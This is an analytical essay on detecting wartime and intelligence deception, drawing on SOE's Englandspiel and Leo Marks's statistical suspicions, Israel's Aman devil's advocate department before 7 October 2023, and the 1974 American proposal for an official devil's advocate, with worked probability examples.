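Churchill set up Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. In November 1941 it parachuted a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and a radio operator, Hubert Lauwers, into the Netherlands. The Germans captured Lauwers the following March and forced him to keep transmitting. SOE's operators put agreed deliberate mistakes, called security checks, in their messages, so that a message without them would warn London that the sender was a prisoner. Lauwers left his out. According to *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), a report on newly released SOE files, he was confident that London would notice. London told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans captured.

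Hermann Giskes, an officer in German military intelligence, expanded this success into the Englandspiel, or England Game. He used the captured radios to ask London for more agents and weapons and to report imaginary sabotage. By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels. Lashmar and Staerck report that SOE had sent 56 agents by October 1943, that the Germans were waiting for 43 of them, and that only eight of the 56 survived. Other accounts give slightly different totals.

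The missing security checks were the plainest sign, and another British service had just acted on a missing check. In February 1942 the Germans arrested Willem van der Reyden, who worked for MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and made him send a message. He deliberately left out his check, and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. SOE's staff replied to one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which told the Germans that the checks existed. The reply suggests that somebody in London had noticed the omission and taken it for carelessness. Lauwers worked the letters CAU and GHT into the beginnings and ends of his messages, without effect.

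Leo Marks, who was responsible for the security of SOE's codes, noticed a less obvious sign. Part of his job was to rescue "indecipherables", messages that nobody could read because the agent had made mistakes in coding. According to Rouse's (1998) review of Marks's memoir, about 20% of messages from every country except the Netherlands were indecipherable in early 1943, while the Netherlands sent none. *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* (Malcher, 2021) explains that operators had to work fast because German teams were trying to trace their transmissions, so errors seemed inevitable. Marks concluded that German cryptographers, who had no need to hurry, were coding the Dutch messages.

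The strength of this evidence depends on the number of messages. If each has a one in five chance of being indecipherable, 20 in a row will all be readable about 1% of the time, and 50 in a row about once in 70,000 times. A very careful operator, with a one in 20 chance of spoiling each message, would send 50 readable ones about 8% of the time. But SOE had many operators in the Netherlands, and it is hard to believe that all its careful coders had gone to one country. Marks had also compared several countries before he found the odd one, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance. With ten countries, odds of one in 70,000 become about one in 7,000, which is still strong evidence.

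Marks later described two tests that resemble Jones's experiments. In one, a British operator ended an exchange with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators routinely did, and the man at the other end at once replied "HH". In the other, Marks sent a message too garbled for any ordinary agent to decode, but he still received an answer. In January 1943 he reported that the Germans probably held all or nearly all the agents. His superiors asked for proof and told him not to discuss the matter, and the Dutch section kept sending agents.

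The main source for these tests is Marks's memoir, which he wrote some 40 years later and which shows him in a good light. However, the files support the wider story. They show that somebody had raised serious doubts about the network as early as July 1942, and that the section's chief ignored the warning. SOE's post-mortem criticised the "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions". That seems to conflict with Marks's claim that he carried out tests, but both accounts could be true if his results never reached the Dutch section.

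### Why London carried on

The Dutch section believed that it was building a resistance movement, and the radio messages seemed to confirm this. A memo of May 1943 described the sabotage organisation as complete, with 420 men in 62 cells. The messages seemed to come from many independent operators, and each new operator seemed to corroborate the others. But all the messages came from Giskes, so the section was counting one enemy network as many sources.

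Each warning sign also had an innocent explanation. A missing security check could mean that an operator was frightened, careless or tired. When London asked for an agent to come home, Giskes reported that the man had met with some disaster, which was believable in an occupied country. A few such reports would be weak evidence of deception. Even if a real network failed to return an agent half the time, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, but someone had to count the failures to notice the pattern.

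Marks was poorly placed to overcome these explanations. He was 22, spoke no Dutch and had no field experience, as The Independent's *Thursday Book*, another review of his memoir, notes. His evidence was statistical and came from the signals staff, while the people who decided whether to send more agents had been corresponding with the supposed network for months.

SOE also had reasons not to want the answer. MI6 hoped to absorb SOE, and later tried to use the Dutch disaster to do so. In the notes to an article on the affair, Van Der Mandele observes that until March 1943 SOE could point to only two other major achievements, its secret armies in France and the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway. He also warns against blaming everything on one stupid section. He suggests that psychologists would probably diagnose "tunnel vision", an unwillingness to consider alternatives to a preferred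 view. Other parts of SOE also missed signs that the enemy had taken over their radios.

Two captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached London through Switzerland. Giskes had guessed where they were going, and used a captured radio to tell SOE, falsely, that they had become German agents. The British locked them up in Brixton prison. SOE had trusted hundreds of false messages, so it distrusted the agents' honest account, which contradicted everything else it believed.

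The two men made a similar mistake about their own side. They were convinced that Major Bingham, the head of the Dutch section, had been helping the Germans, because they could not otherwise explain what had happened. British investigators found nothing to support the charge. M. R. D. Foot, the official historian of SOE, attributed the affair to good German police work and to incompetence in London, which can produce as many anomalies as a deliberate plot.

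Whaley and Busby's term "ombudsman" normally means an official who investigates complaints independently of the department concerned. SOE had no such official. Marks could report his suspicion only through superiors who had to deal with the Dutch section, which could reject it.

### Noticing an anomaly and losing it again

In 2001 Paul Johnson and colleagues, who had tested how experienced auditors deal with manipulated company accounts, proposed a general explanation for such failures. They argued that people reason well about events they meet often and badly about rare ones such as deception. Stech and Elsässer take a list of four errors from their work. Analysts may miss an anomaly or dismiss it too early. They may attribute it to a gap in collection or a processing error. They may accept that it is odd without recognising it as a sign of deception. Or they may suspect deception but fail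 to connect it with the adversary's goals, and so never test the idea against all the evidence.

The Dutch section's troubles began mainly with the second error, because somebody noticed the missing checks but treated them as a lapse by the operator. Because of the fourth error, nobody then connected the separate oddities. If an officer had asked what the Germans would gain by running a false resistance movement, the obvious answer would have been that SOE would deliver agents, weapons and aircraft to them. He could then have predicted that newly dropped agents would confirm one another's reports, that none would ever come home, and that the aircraft would be in danger. The files already contained much of the evidence for these predictions.

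Different errors need different remedies; training people to spot anomalies, for example, would have done little for a section that had seen them and explained them away. Stech and Elsässer match a method to each error: Whaley and Busby's to the first, Jones's to the second, Heuer's matrix to the third, and a model of fraud detection by Johnson and colleagues to the fourth. Their list shows where an analysis can fail, but they give no figures for how often people make each error. By 2004 they had adapted only the matrix, and they illustrated it with Midway, where they knew the outcome.

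### Honest sources are odd too

The belief that an analyst needs only one mistake assumes that honest sources make none. Suppose that any single detail looks odd 10% of the time when a source is lying and 5% of the time when he is honest, and that the details are independent:

| What the analyst finds | Honest source | Lying source |
|---|---|---|
| At least one oddity among 10 details | 40% | 65% |
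| At least two oddities among 10 details | 9% | 26% |
| At least one oddity among 100 details | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Average number of oddities among 100 details | 5 | 10 |

When an analyst checks ten details, a single oddity is weak evidence of a lie. Two are better evidence, but if he insists on two, he will miss about three quarters of the lies. When he checks a hundred details, finding an oddity is almost no evidence of a lie, because he would have found one even if the source were honest. More information helps only if he counts the oddities and knows how many to expect from an honest source.

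Bagley's long list of oddities in Nosenko's story lacked that comparison. Nobody had put a defector known to be genuine through the same interrogation, with the same poor translations, to see how many oddities he would produce. Marks, by contrast, knew how often messages from other occupied countries were indecipherable, so he could see that the Dutch figure was suspiciously low, even though a message without mistakes is normally a good thing.

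This kind of comparison is often unavailable. SOE received messages from its agents all the time, but governments seldom plan surprise attacks, and no analyst has records of a hundred genuine exercises on the Soviet border to compare with the German one of 1941. An analyst can still check parts of the operation, such as the amount of ammunition, against what armies usually take on exercises. To judge the whole operation, he has to rely on his own idea of what looks normal, which comes from the beliefs the deceiver is exploiting.

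The bias that makes alertness backfire can also affect the search. An analyst will naturally examine an unwelcome report more closely than a welcome one. Suppose he checks 100 details of a true report that contradicts him, but only 10 details of a planted report that supports him. At the rates in the table, he will find an average of five oddities in the true report and one in the planted report. Both counts are correct, but he will suspect the honest source. SOE's treatment of the escaped agents followed this pattern, since investigators questioned them in prison while the Dutch section accepted the radio messages it received.

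McPherson (2010), in *Deception Recognition*, a student paper for the US Naval War College, warned that identifying deception takes more than a single anomaly. He found that American military doctrine covered planning a deception in detail but detecting one hardly at all. The manual on military deception had a paragraph headed "Detection of Adversary Deception", but it discussed what to do after discovering a deception. He wanted important commands to keep a small permanent team to detect deception, because ordinary military analysts usually spend no more than three years on an adversary and rarely have time to study the subject. The team would follow an eight-phase procedure that American instructors taught. It would start with anomalies and the adversary's history of deception, consider how the adversary might carry one out, and then direct further intelligence collection. McPherson writes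 that the procedure has worked at the strategic level, but he gives no cases.

The adversary's history is a less reliable guide than it seems. *Cyber Counterdeception* summarises Whaley's finding that some cultures are more deceptive than others, but only in certain periods. A country's armed forces may also deceive much more than its diplomats or businesses. Assuming that a nation has always been cunning therefore gives an analyst a poor base rate.

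McPherson's main example also shows that an analyst's conclusions can depend on which deception they suspect. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that United Nations inspectors and Iraq itself had destroyed his chemical and biological weapons, and that he had kept this secret to deter an Iranian attack. McPherson argues that teams trained to recognise deception might have prevented the 2003 war. They might have, if they had considered that Iraq was pretending to have weapons. But the American government already accused Iraq of a different deception, hiding real weapons. A team that suspected the same could have treated every missing weapon as further proof of concealment.

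### A deceiver who adds mistakes

If analysts look for messages that are too perfect, a deceiver can add imperfections. Giskes could have had his cryptographers garble one message in five, and Marks's statistic would have looked normal. This would have taken almost no effort, but the Germans would have needed to know how often free agents made mistakes and to realise that somebody in London was counting them. A search for incongruities therefore works best while the enemy does not know which details the analyst checks. SOE gave away this kind of information when it told a captive operator to use his security checks.

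If the Germans had copied the average error rate by adding random errors, Jones's advice to look at variation as well as averages could still have exposed them. Real mistakes come from haste and habit, so they form patterns that random errors lack. An operator may make more mistakes when a direction-finding car is near, or repeatedly misspell the same word, and a colleague will have different weaknesses. The Germans could then have imitated each operator's habits. Each added detail gives the deceiver more to get right, but the analyst also needs more genuine messages to tell a real pattern from an accident, and he may run out of them first.

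The deceiver can also use flaws to discredit the truth. Giskes did so when he gave London a reason to distrust the two escaped agents before they arrived. An analyst who knows that the enemy plants oddities has to ask whom each one helps, and that requires the judgments about the enemy's plans that the method was supposed to avoid.

Some signs are much harder to fake than others. Giskes could supply any message London wanted to read, but he could not send a loyal agent back to London to describe the resistance in person. Asking for an agent to return was therefore a better test than asking any number of questions by radio. SOE did ask, but it learned nothing because it accepted each excuse separately.

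### Independent channels and lists made in advance

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had information about the Netherlands that did not come by radio. Its crews flew to the dropping zones unopposed, which seemed "too bloody perfect". German fighters and guns attacked the aircraft on the way home. Lashmar and Staerck put the losses at 11 aircraft, and a later War Cabinet note described them as "abnormally high". The RAF suspended the flights after May 1943. The losses were reason enough to stop, so it did not have to decide whether the Dutch agents were genuine.

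This channel was not wholly independent, because the Germans controlled what the crews met as well as what the radios sent. But the Germans needed the aircraft to arrive safely with their cargo and also wanted to shoot them down. These conflicting aims produced a pattern that a flourishing resistance did not explain well. Van Der Mandele notes that the squadrons that carried agents had very high losses in general, so the RAF still needed to compare losses on flights to the Netherlands with those on similar flights to Belgium or France.

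An independent channel helps with several of the method's weaknesses. An analyst can compare two accounts of the same event, so he depends less on his own sense of what is normal. A deceiver who adds realistic mistakes to one channel has to make them agree with the other. But an analyst can still explain away the evidence from an independent channel. SOE, for example, had both the aircraft losses and Marks's report by the spring of 1943.

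Incongruities are harder to explain away if the analyst has written down in advance what he expects to see. Stech and Elsässer have analysts list the events that a deception would cause. An analyst who has named ten signs beforehand can't search a hundred details for the ones he wants. He also has to check the same ten in reports that please him, and notice when an expected sign is missing. But the list can't include a sign that nobody thought of beforehand, such as the one Marks discovered.

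SOE and its agents had also agreed on a sign in advance, the security check, but it failed because the Dutch section had not committed to a response. MI6 had been ready to break off contact. A rule that strict can cut off many honest operators. If they forget the check in 10% of messages, a service that cuts them off at the first omission will lose 65% of them within ten messages. If their lapses were independent, a rule of three omissions in a row would cut off fewer than 1% of them over ten messages, and it would catch a prisoner who always left out the check by his third message. The section could also have stopped dropping agents while it investigated, without abandoning the operator. No such rule would catch a prisoner who revealed his check to the enemy.

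Giskes ended the game on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message to the heads of the Dutch section. SOE started again, dropping new agents with nobody waiting for them on the ground. The Independent reports that the Germans caught two of them, and that this time London correctly understood the deliberate mistakes in their messages.

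## The record of official devil's advocates in Israel and the United States

Leo Marks had good evidence that the Germans had captured SOE's Dutch agents, but he could not get the officers who kept sending more agents to consider it. An official devil's advocate is supposed to be able to get such evidence considered, because the people who hold the prevailing view expect to receive his papers. Israel has had such an office for about fifty years. Senior American intelligence officials debated a similar one in 1974 and 1975, then let the idea drop.

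### What Israel created after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, before Israel had called up enough reserves. Israeli military intelligence had watched them prepare but assumed they would wait until they had a stronger air force.

A state commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It blamed the dominance of military intelligence (Aman, after its Hebrew initials), whose assessment was the only one the government received. According to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), the commission's main proposals were to give the prime minister an intelligence adviser from outside the army and to confine Aman to military questions. The Foreign Ministry would take over political analysis, and Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) would set up an analysis unit.

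Israel also set up a department inside Aman to criticise Aman's own assessments. It is formally called the review department and nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic debate that means roughly "the opposite is more reasonable".

Most of the larger reforms did not last. Zvi Zamir, who had led Mossad in 1973, blamed Aman for refusing to change and ministers for not wanting the prime minister to gain so much control over intelligence. Later inquiries made similar proposals, which fared little better. The review department survived, perhaps because it threatened nobody's position. Aman remained responsible for the national estimate, and the critic reported to Aman's chief.

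In *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a history of the department, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) think the department's long survival suggests that it has become established. They also admit that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubt its value. Aman's chief supported the book's publication and wrote an introduction, so it is not an independent assessment.

### How the department works

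The department is small, and its members are junior to the people they criticise. The former heads and staff whom Sternberg and colleagues thank range in rank from major to colonel, while Aman's chief is a major general. In an opinion article for The Jerusalem Post, a former deputy foreign minister argues that an officer in this position will struggle to win promotion, because it depends on the authority he must criticise. Tamir Hayman, a recent chief of Aman, decided to make the department civilian, but press reports describe its head in 2023 as an officer.

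The department also has limited access to information. According to the same article, the staff have to rely mainly on finished reports and summaries because there is too much raw intelligence for so few people to read. The people who wrote those summaries have already decided what matters, so the department may never see the detail that would have supported its case. The head of the department does have wide access to readers. In September 2023 he sent two papers to decision-makers in the army and the government, and argued his case in person at two senior meetings.

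Israel's devil's advocate department has more choice about what to challenge and how than the film *World War Z* suggests. In the film, an Israeli official explains that if nine advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth must argue that it is real. *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's 2024 book review for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes the department's choices.

The critic must first work out what the analysts are claiming, which is often difficult because their papers are vague or mix several arguments. He can't argue against "the enemy wants calm, but the situation could deteriorate", because every outcome fits it. The critic then decides whether to challenge particular details or the whole picture, and chooses one of four starting points. Judging by the names Sternberg and colleagues give them, he can argue the opposite case, produce a parallel assessment as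 the analysts' "shadow", develop an alternative explanation, or check the work as a colleague would. In each case he has to put the existing assessment aside and start afresh. Finally, he decides how widely to circulate the result.

The devil's advocate also has to decide how closely to work with the analysts. The department was founded to shock and unsettle them, but that makes enemies. If analysts avoid him, he will miss what they said and did, and they can dismiss his paper for getting the facts wrong. If he consults them, he gets the facts right but may come to see the problem as they do. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a balance. They also found that the department's effectiveness depended heavily on how much Aman's chief trusted its head, so even a formally independent critic needs the goodwill of the person he criticises.

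### Cases before 2023

The few cases that people remember are a poor measure of the department's record, because nobody remembers the times it contradicted a correct judgment. Suppose it writes 20 opposing papers a year, and the prevailing judgment is wrong one time in ten. Over fifty years, a department that chose its targets at random would contradict 900 correct judgments and 100 false ones, some of them before famous disasters.

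Aman suspected that Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977 was a cover for an attack, so a true devil's advocate should have argued that Sadat meant what he said. Accounts of the episode concentrate on Aman and its chief, Shlomo Gazit, and the visit is not among the four cases that Sternberg and colleagues examine in detail. Without knowing what the department argued, we can learn little about its influence from Aman's mistaken estimate.

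The episode does show a limit on what any critic inside Aman could have done. Before the visit, Moshe Dayan, then foreign minister, was in secret contact with Sadat's emissary in Morocco. Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, notes that nobody told Gazit about this. The contacts were probably the best evidence that Egypt wanted peace, and a critic who depended on Aman's files would not have known about them either.

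The other limit was the memory of 1973. In Oren's account, when Syria seemed to be preparing an attack soon after that war, Gazit gave Dayan "18 options" so that nobody could accuse Aman of optimism again. Israel had created the review department to prevent another failure to warn, a purpose that fits badly with telling a frightened organisation that an alarming report is harmless.

Two of the four cases in the book are Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000 and the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010. The Lebanon chapter covers the decision to leave and its consequences. Forecasts of those consequences are hard to score. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, seized three Israeli soldiers in October 2000, but a full war did not follow until 2006, so an analyst who had predicted calm and one who had predicted war could both claim to be right, depending on the date they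 chose. Aman did not foresee the Arab uprisings, so any warning the department gave did not change the official view. Aman failed because it misunderstood a society, not because an enemy had misled it.

The clearest success on record for a devil's advocate did not save any lives. During the 2006 war, a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, reports that the devil's advocate had already argued that reports showed Hezbollah had Iranian missiles that could hit ships. The article presents this as a case where the advocate had an impact, but his argument did not change what the crew did.

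This was a favourable case for a devil's advocate because the disagreement concerned a specific fact, some reports supported the minority view, and the precaution had few drawbacks. An officer who gave the advocate's claim even a 5% chance of being right should have switched the system on. The department could have asked the navy to do this, and its superiors could then have checked whether the navy had done it.

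The book's fourth case is the nuclear reactor that Israel discovered in Syria. Like the missile, the reactor was something an enemy had hidden and Israel had to find. Unlike Hamas's actions in 2023, neither case tests whether the department can resist a story that agrees with what Aman already believes.

### The warnings of September 2023

Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli leaders and intelligence officers believed Israel had deterred Hamas, the movement that governed Gaza. They thought Hamas valued its rule of Gaza too highly to risk a war, and that its leader there, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Roll traces much of this belief to the political leadership, which based its Palestinian policy on it. Stein (2024) likewise argues that explanations of the surprise should include leaders' worldviews and political priorities, as well as faults in reasoning within intelligence organisations.

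Hamas gave Israel reason to keep believing this by staying out of Israel's short wars with Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli analysts also expected foreign aid and jobs in Israel to make people in Gaza less willing to fight, according to LiFO's *Το Ισραήλ ανασχεδιάζει τη στρατιωτική του προσέγγιση μετά την επίθεση της Χαμάς* (2025), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report. Restraint is an easy way to deceive, and it was weak evidence of Hamas's intentions, because Hamas would have stayed out of those wars whether it wanted quiet or was saving its strength for a larger one.

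The head of the review department challenged the belief directly. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent out papers on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. His reasons were that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and that the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Both developments threatened Hamas, so it had a motive to act before they went further. He made the same argument at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a weekly debate in front of Aman's chief the next day.

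This account is based on a letter, obtained by Israel's Channel 12, that the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning, but he named dates and documents that others could check. He wrote that the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, though that does not show how many of them read the papers.

Other people had different evidence of the threat. Over a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for a large assault across the border, which it code-named Jericho Wall. On 19 September 2023 Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, issued a dossier on Hamas's training for such an invasion. Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* that Hamas's elite forces had rehearsed raids on towns and army posts and studied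 how to hold hostages. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, identified only as "Vav", then emailed several officers that "the sword is coming". The intelligence officer of the division guarding the Gaza border dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary".

The review department had the motive, and Unit 8200 had the plan and the preparations:

| | Review department's papers | Unit 8200's dossier and emails |
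|---|---|---|
| Why Hamas would attack | To stop diplomatic changes that threatened it | Little explanation |
| What it would do | Start a "confrontation" | Invade, raid towns and posts, take hostages |
| Main evidence | Public political developments | Hamas's plan and exercises |
| Readers | Leaders of the army and the government | Intelligence officers |

Suppose an official put the chance of a major attack in the coming weeks at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the political argument had a likelihood ratio of 3, it would raise the probability to about 3%. If the evidence of training had a likelihood ratio of 4, it would raise the original 1% to about 4%. If the official required a 5% chance before paying for extra troops, neither piece of evidence alone would be enough. But if the two are independent, considering both gives odds of 12 to 99, or about 11%, which is well above the threshold.

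In Ben-Zvi's terms, the department challenged the strategic assumption, while Vav reported the tactical indicators. The arguments the officer described in his letter did not draw on Jericho Wall or the exercises. If his staff relied on summaries by analysts who thought the plan was a fantasy, they would have had little reason to notice it.

General warnings were plentiful. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes two letters to Prime Minister Netanyahu from Brigadier General Amit Saar, who led Aman's research division. In at least one, he included Hamas in a warning about escalation but did not focus on Gaza. In July, Ronen Bar, head of the domestic security service Shin Bet, told Netanyahu that "war is coming". Netanyahu's circle rejected these claims. Two weeks before the attack, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the commander of Unit 8200 wrote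 to his staff that the failure of 1973 could happen again and asked them to be more vigilant. His letter illustrates Heuer's objection to alertness, since the staff already had the decisive plan and the dossier on Hamas's training.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

The army began publishing the results of its inquiries in February 2025. According to Roll's summary, Aman's officers misread the preparations because they believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Sinwar wanted quiet. Evidence to the contrary was available even in the last hours, but nobody used it to question this belief.

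Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers had several signs of unusual activity that night, but also many reassuring ones. Some of the warnings were so secret that senior officers received only part of the information. Intelligence staff also decided not to alert the troops, because Hamas watched Israeli movements and might have realised that Israel had detected its secret activities. A panel of experts later examined 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد 3 سنوات على «7 أكتوبر»... ماذا غيّرت إسرائيل في أجهزتها الاستخبارية؟* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that a different analysis of that night's information could have led to a higher state of alert.

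These findings make it hard to blame the failure on the lack of a devil's advocate, because there was one and he disputed the relevant judgment. Roll writes that 2023 was in some ways worse than 1973, partly because no senior figure in 2023 spent months promoting a different view. The department intervened four times, all within one week, and its head had no authority to order an alert or redirect intelligence collection.

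Sincere dissent did no better than assigned dissent. Laboratory studies suggest that people think harder when an opponent is sincere. Vav believed what she wrote and had studied the evidence closely, but her sincerity made no difference to a more senior officer, who thought Hamas incapable of the attack and could ignore her.

Aman has since decided to strengthen the review department, and a Bloomberg report summarised by LiFO lists the department's revival among the army's reforms. According to Ynet's *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*, Aman as a whole now gives minority assessments more prominence, puts less weight on reassuring signs, and has a new centre that combines warnings from several fronts. Ynet's *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* describes a related aim of making headquarters take challenges from junior staff seriously.

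Giving less weight to reassuring signs makes sense against a deceiver who can stage them, as Hamas could stage quiet on the border. But discounting all reassuring signs loses useful evidence, because some are hard to fake. If an army sends its ammunition back to distant depots, that is good evidence that it will not attack this week. Aman needs to discount only the signs that an enemy can easily produce.

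In October 2026, at a conference on the lessons of the attack, the army's leaders went further and called for plans based on what an enemy can do rather than what he seems to intend. Fabian (2026), in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military*, reports that the army will update its threat scenarios every six months and be ready for a surprise attack even if deterrence and warning both fail. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave Vav a certificate and condemned a culture of pleasing superiors.

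Of all these changes, planning by capability protects most directly against a lie that confirms a belief. An enemy who persuades Israel that he wants peace gains less if troop levels on the border don't depend on what Israel thinks he intends. This requires a larger standing force, whatever the enemy's intentions. Even then, Hamas could have hidden some of its capabilities, which Israeli officers had also underestimated.

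The former deputy foreign minister proposes an independent national review body that reports to the prime minister, the defence minister and parliament. It would have a legal mandate, access to raw intelligence from every agency, and staff who had not spent their careers in the army. This would address several of the department's weaknesses, because Aman's chief would not control the new body's staff or information. But in 2023 the political leaders shared Aman's belief and rejected warnings from the head of Shin Bet, who was outside Aman's control. Reporting to parliament might help more, because opposition members have less reason to defend the government's assumptions.

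It is too early to know whether the reforms work. Al Jazeera's *عيون إسرائيل العمياء.. من صدمة الطوفان إلى مفاجآت حزب الله وإيران* reports that in the 2026 war the head of Israel's Northern Command admitted that Hezbollah's recovery had surprised the army. It also cites accounts of Israeli estimates that Iran would have difficulty closing the Strait of Hormuz, and that bombing and unrest together could bring down its government. Some of these judgments came from Mossad, which has never had an effective review body of this kind. Misjudgments continued after the reforms began, but finding out whether Aman now makes fewer of them would require counting its correct estimates too.

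### The American proposal of 1974

The 1973 war also surprised American intelligence. On the morning it began, the CIA's daily bulletin stated that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, agreed with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the agencies had lacked interpretation more than facts. Within weeks, Colby wrote that they needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

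Declassified memoranda show that this request led to at least one trial. In January 1974 Daniel Graham, a general on Colby's staff, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists. Graham wanted to continue experimenting, particularly with estimates that every agency had approved year after year. He suggested adding an artificial dissent to these estimates in an annex, clearly marked as artificial. They were the right target, since a deception that confirms a shared belief will produce this kind of unanimity. But readers would have known from the label that the dissent might not be anyone's real view.

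Colby's staff spent most of the year on a formal proposal, completed in November 1974. They based it mainly on interviews with current and former managers of intelligence analysis, whose products the advocate would attack. Most of the managers opposed a permanent office. They thought analysts and their immediate supervisors should argue out disagreements while drafting a paper. They also thought many papers had deadlines too short for a separate challenge. Some thought a person known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. Others asked what a president was supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies did not accept.

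The staff listed many possible arrangements, ranging from an occasional critic or consultant, to a panel of three or four distinguished people, to an office as large as the whole group of national intelligence officers, who supervised major estimates. The study's most revealing conclusion was that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real effect on their work.

Managers may have had good reasons as well as selfish ones for not wanting a powerful office, since it could delay urgent papers and fill them with implausible objections. But if a government adopts whatever reforms the people being challenged will accept, it should expect a weak critic. Israel's experience fits this pattern, since the reforms that would have taken responsibilities from Aman faded away, while the small department under Aman's control lasted.

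Richard Shryock, who had led the staff's study of the 1973 failure, wanted the challenge to help analysts before they reached a conclusion. He identified three hazards of their work: preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus, and following daily reports too closely. He thought the critic should be someone free of all three, even if that person knew less about the subject. Heuer saw the same advantage in ministers who come late to a crisis.

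George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, replied in a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He agreed that analysts should take special care with near-unanimous judgments on vital matters, but he thought an institution built on opposing the majority implied that majorities are always wrong. That overstated the proposal, since a critic can test a judgment that turns out to be right. Carver's stronger argument was that his officers were already supposed to encourage debate.

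General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. The national intelligence officers would make sure papers included minority views. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Carver, who opposed a formal mechanism, would decide when to appoint a devil's advocate.

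Limiting the advocate to important cases would have kept his objections from becoming routine. But "clearly controversial" papers have the least need for an appointed critic, because they already have real opponents. A successful deception like the one that fooled Stalin produces little controversy. A paper based on such a deception could still have qualified under the other two conditions if Carver judged the subject dangerous enough.

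The published documents contain no record of a decision by Colby, and no such office was created, most likely because the managers opposed it. Congress also began major investigations of the CIA in 1975, and the proposal lost its sponsor when President Ford replaced Colby at the end of that year.

US officials returned to the idea several times. In 1976 the government let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. They produced a polemic against the CIA's analysts, and it soon leaked. In 1982 a senior review panel recommended trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects, eight years after Graham had begun doing so. Lasting units, among them the CIA's Red Cell and a devil's advocate at the Defense Intelligence Agency, came only after the attacks of September 2001. In 2005 a presidential commission that studied the false estimates of Iraqi weapons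 called for more contrarian analysis, but it warned that critics must do more than take a harder line, as Team B had done. The same caution applies to the Israeli department, because it was created after a failure to warn.

### What an assigned objection is worth

The best-known criticism of devil's advocates is that people discount them because disagreeing is their job. This is rational up to a point, because an advocate who opposes every judgment will object whether it is right or wrong. A reader can therefore learn only from the content of his objection.

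An advocate who chooses his targets conveys more. Suppose that one in ten prevailing judgments is wrong:

| How the advocate works | Objects to correct judgments | Objects to false judgments | Chance that the judgment is wrong, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must oppose everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Chooses targets with some skill | 15% | 60% | 31% |
| Chooses with the same skill, but the same lie has fooled him | 15% | 15% | 10% |

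An objection from the second advocate triples a reader's estimate that the judgment is wrong, even before the reader looks at his arguments. If he says nothing, the estimate falls from 10% to 5%. The third advocate, in the last row, represents another standard criticism, that the department shares its parent's assumptions and sources. When an enemy has corrupted the reports that everyone uses, he objects to false judgments no more often than to true ones. His silence may then do harm, because readers who do not know that the lie has fooled him will find it as reassuring as the second advocate's, although it is not evidence that the judgment is right.

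The department's papers of September 2023 partly avoided this problem because they drew on the Saudi negotiations, which Hamas could not fabricate, though it could influence what Aman thought about its intentions. An advocate who reasons from facts outside the enemy's control has something like an independent channel, even without secret sources. But such facts rarely reveal when or how an attack will come, and officers need some idea of both before they can act.

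Repeated warnings cause a different problem. Imagine that a department writes 20 alarming papers a year and that one real attack comes in ten years. Even if the department always warns of the real attack, only one of its 200 papers will be followed by an attack. A reader who stops paying attention will be right the other 199 times. If every paper calls for an expensive response, leaders will ignore nearly all of them, so the response should match the odds. A chance of 1 in 200 may justify a phone call or a drone flight, but not mobilising reserves.

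Defenders of the Israeli department reject scoring it by how often it is right. Sternberg and colleagues think its success lies in encouraging competition over how to interpret events, which pushes analysts to improve their work and reveal the assumptions behind it. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, Claver, who holds that post, similarly argues that systematic questioning prevents complacency and gives leaders more confidence in what they read. An advocate can indeed be useful in these ways even when he is wrong.

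This defence needs its own evidence, because otherwise no failure could count against it. If criticism improves analysis, papers the department has reviewed should be clearer and more accurate than similar unreviewed papers. Aman could choose papers for review at random and compare the two groups a few years later. Greater confidence among leaders would be a poor measure of success, since they were already too confident in 2023.

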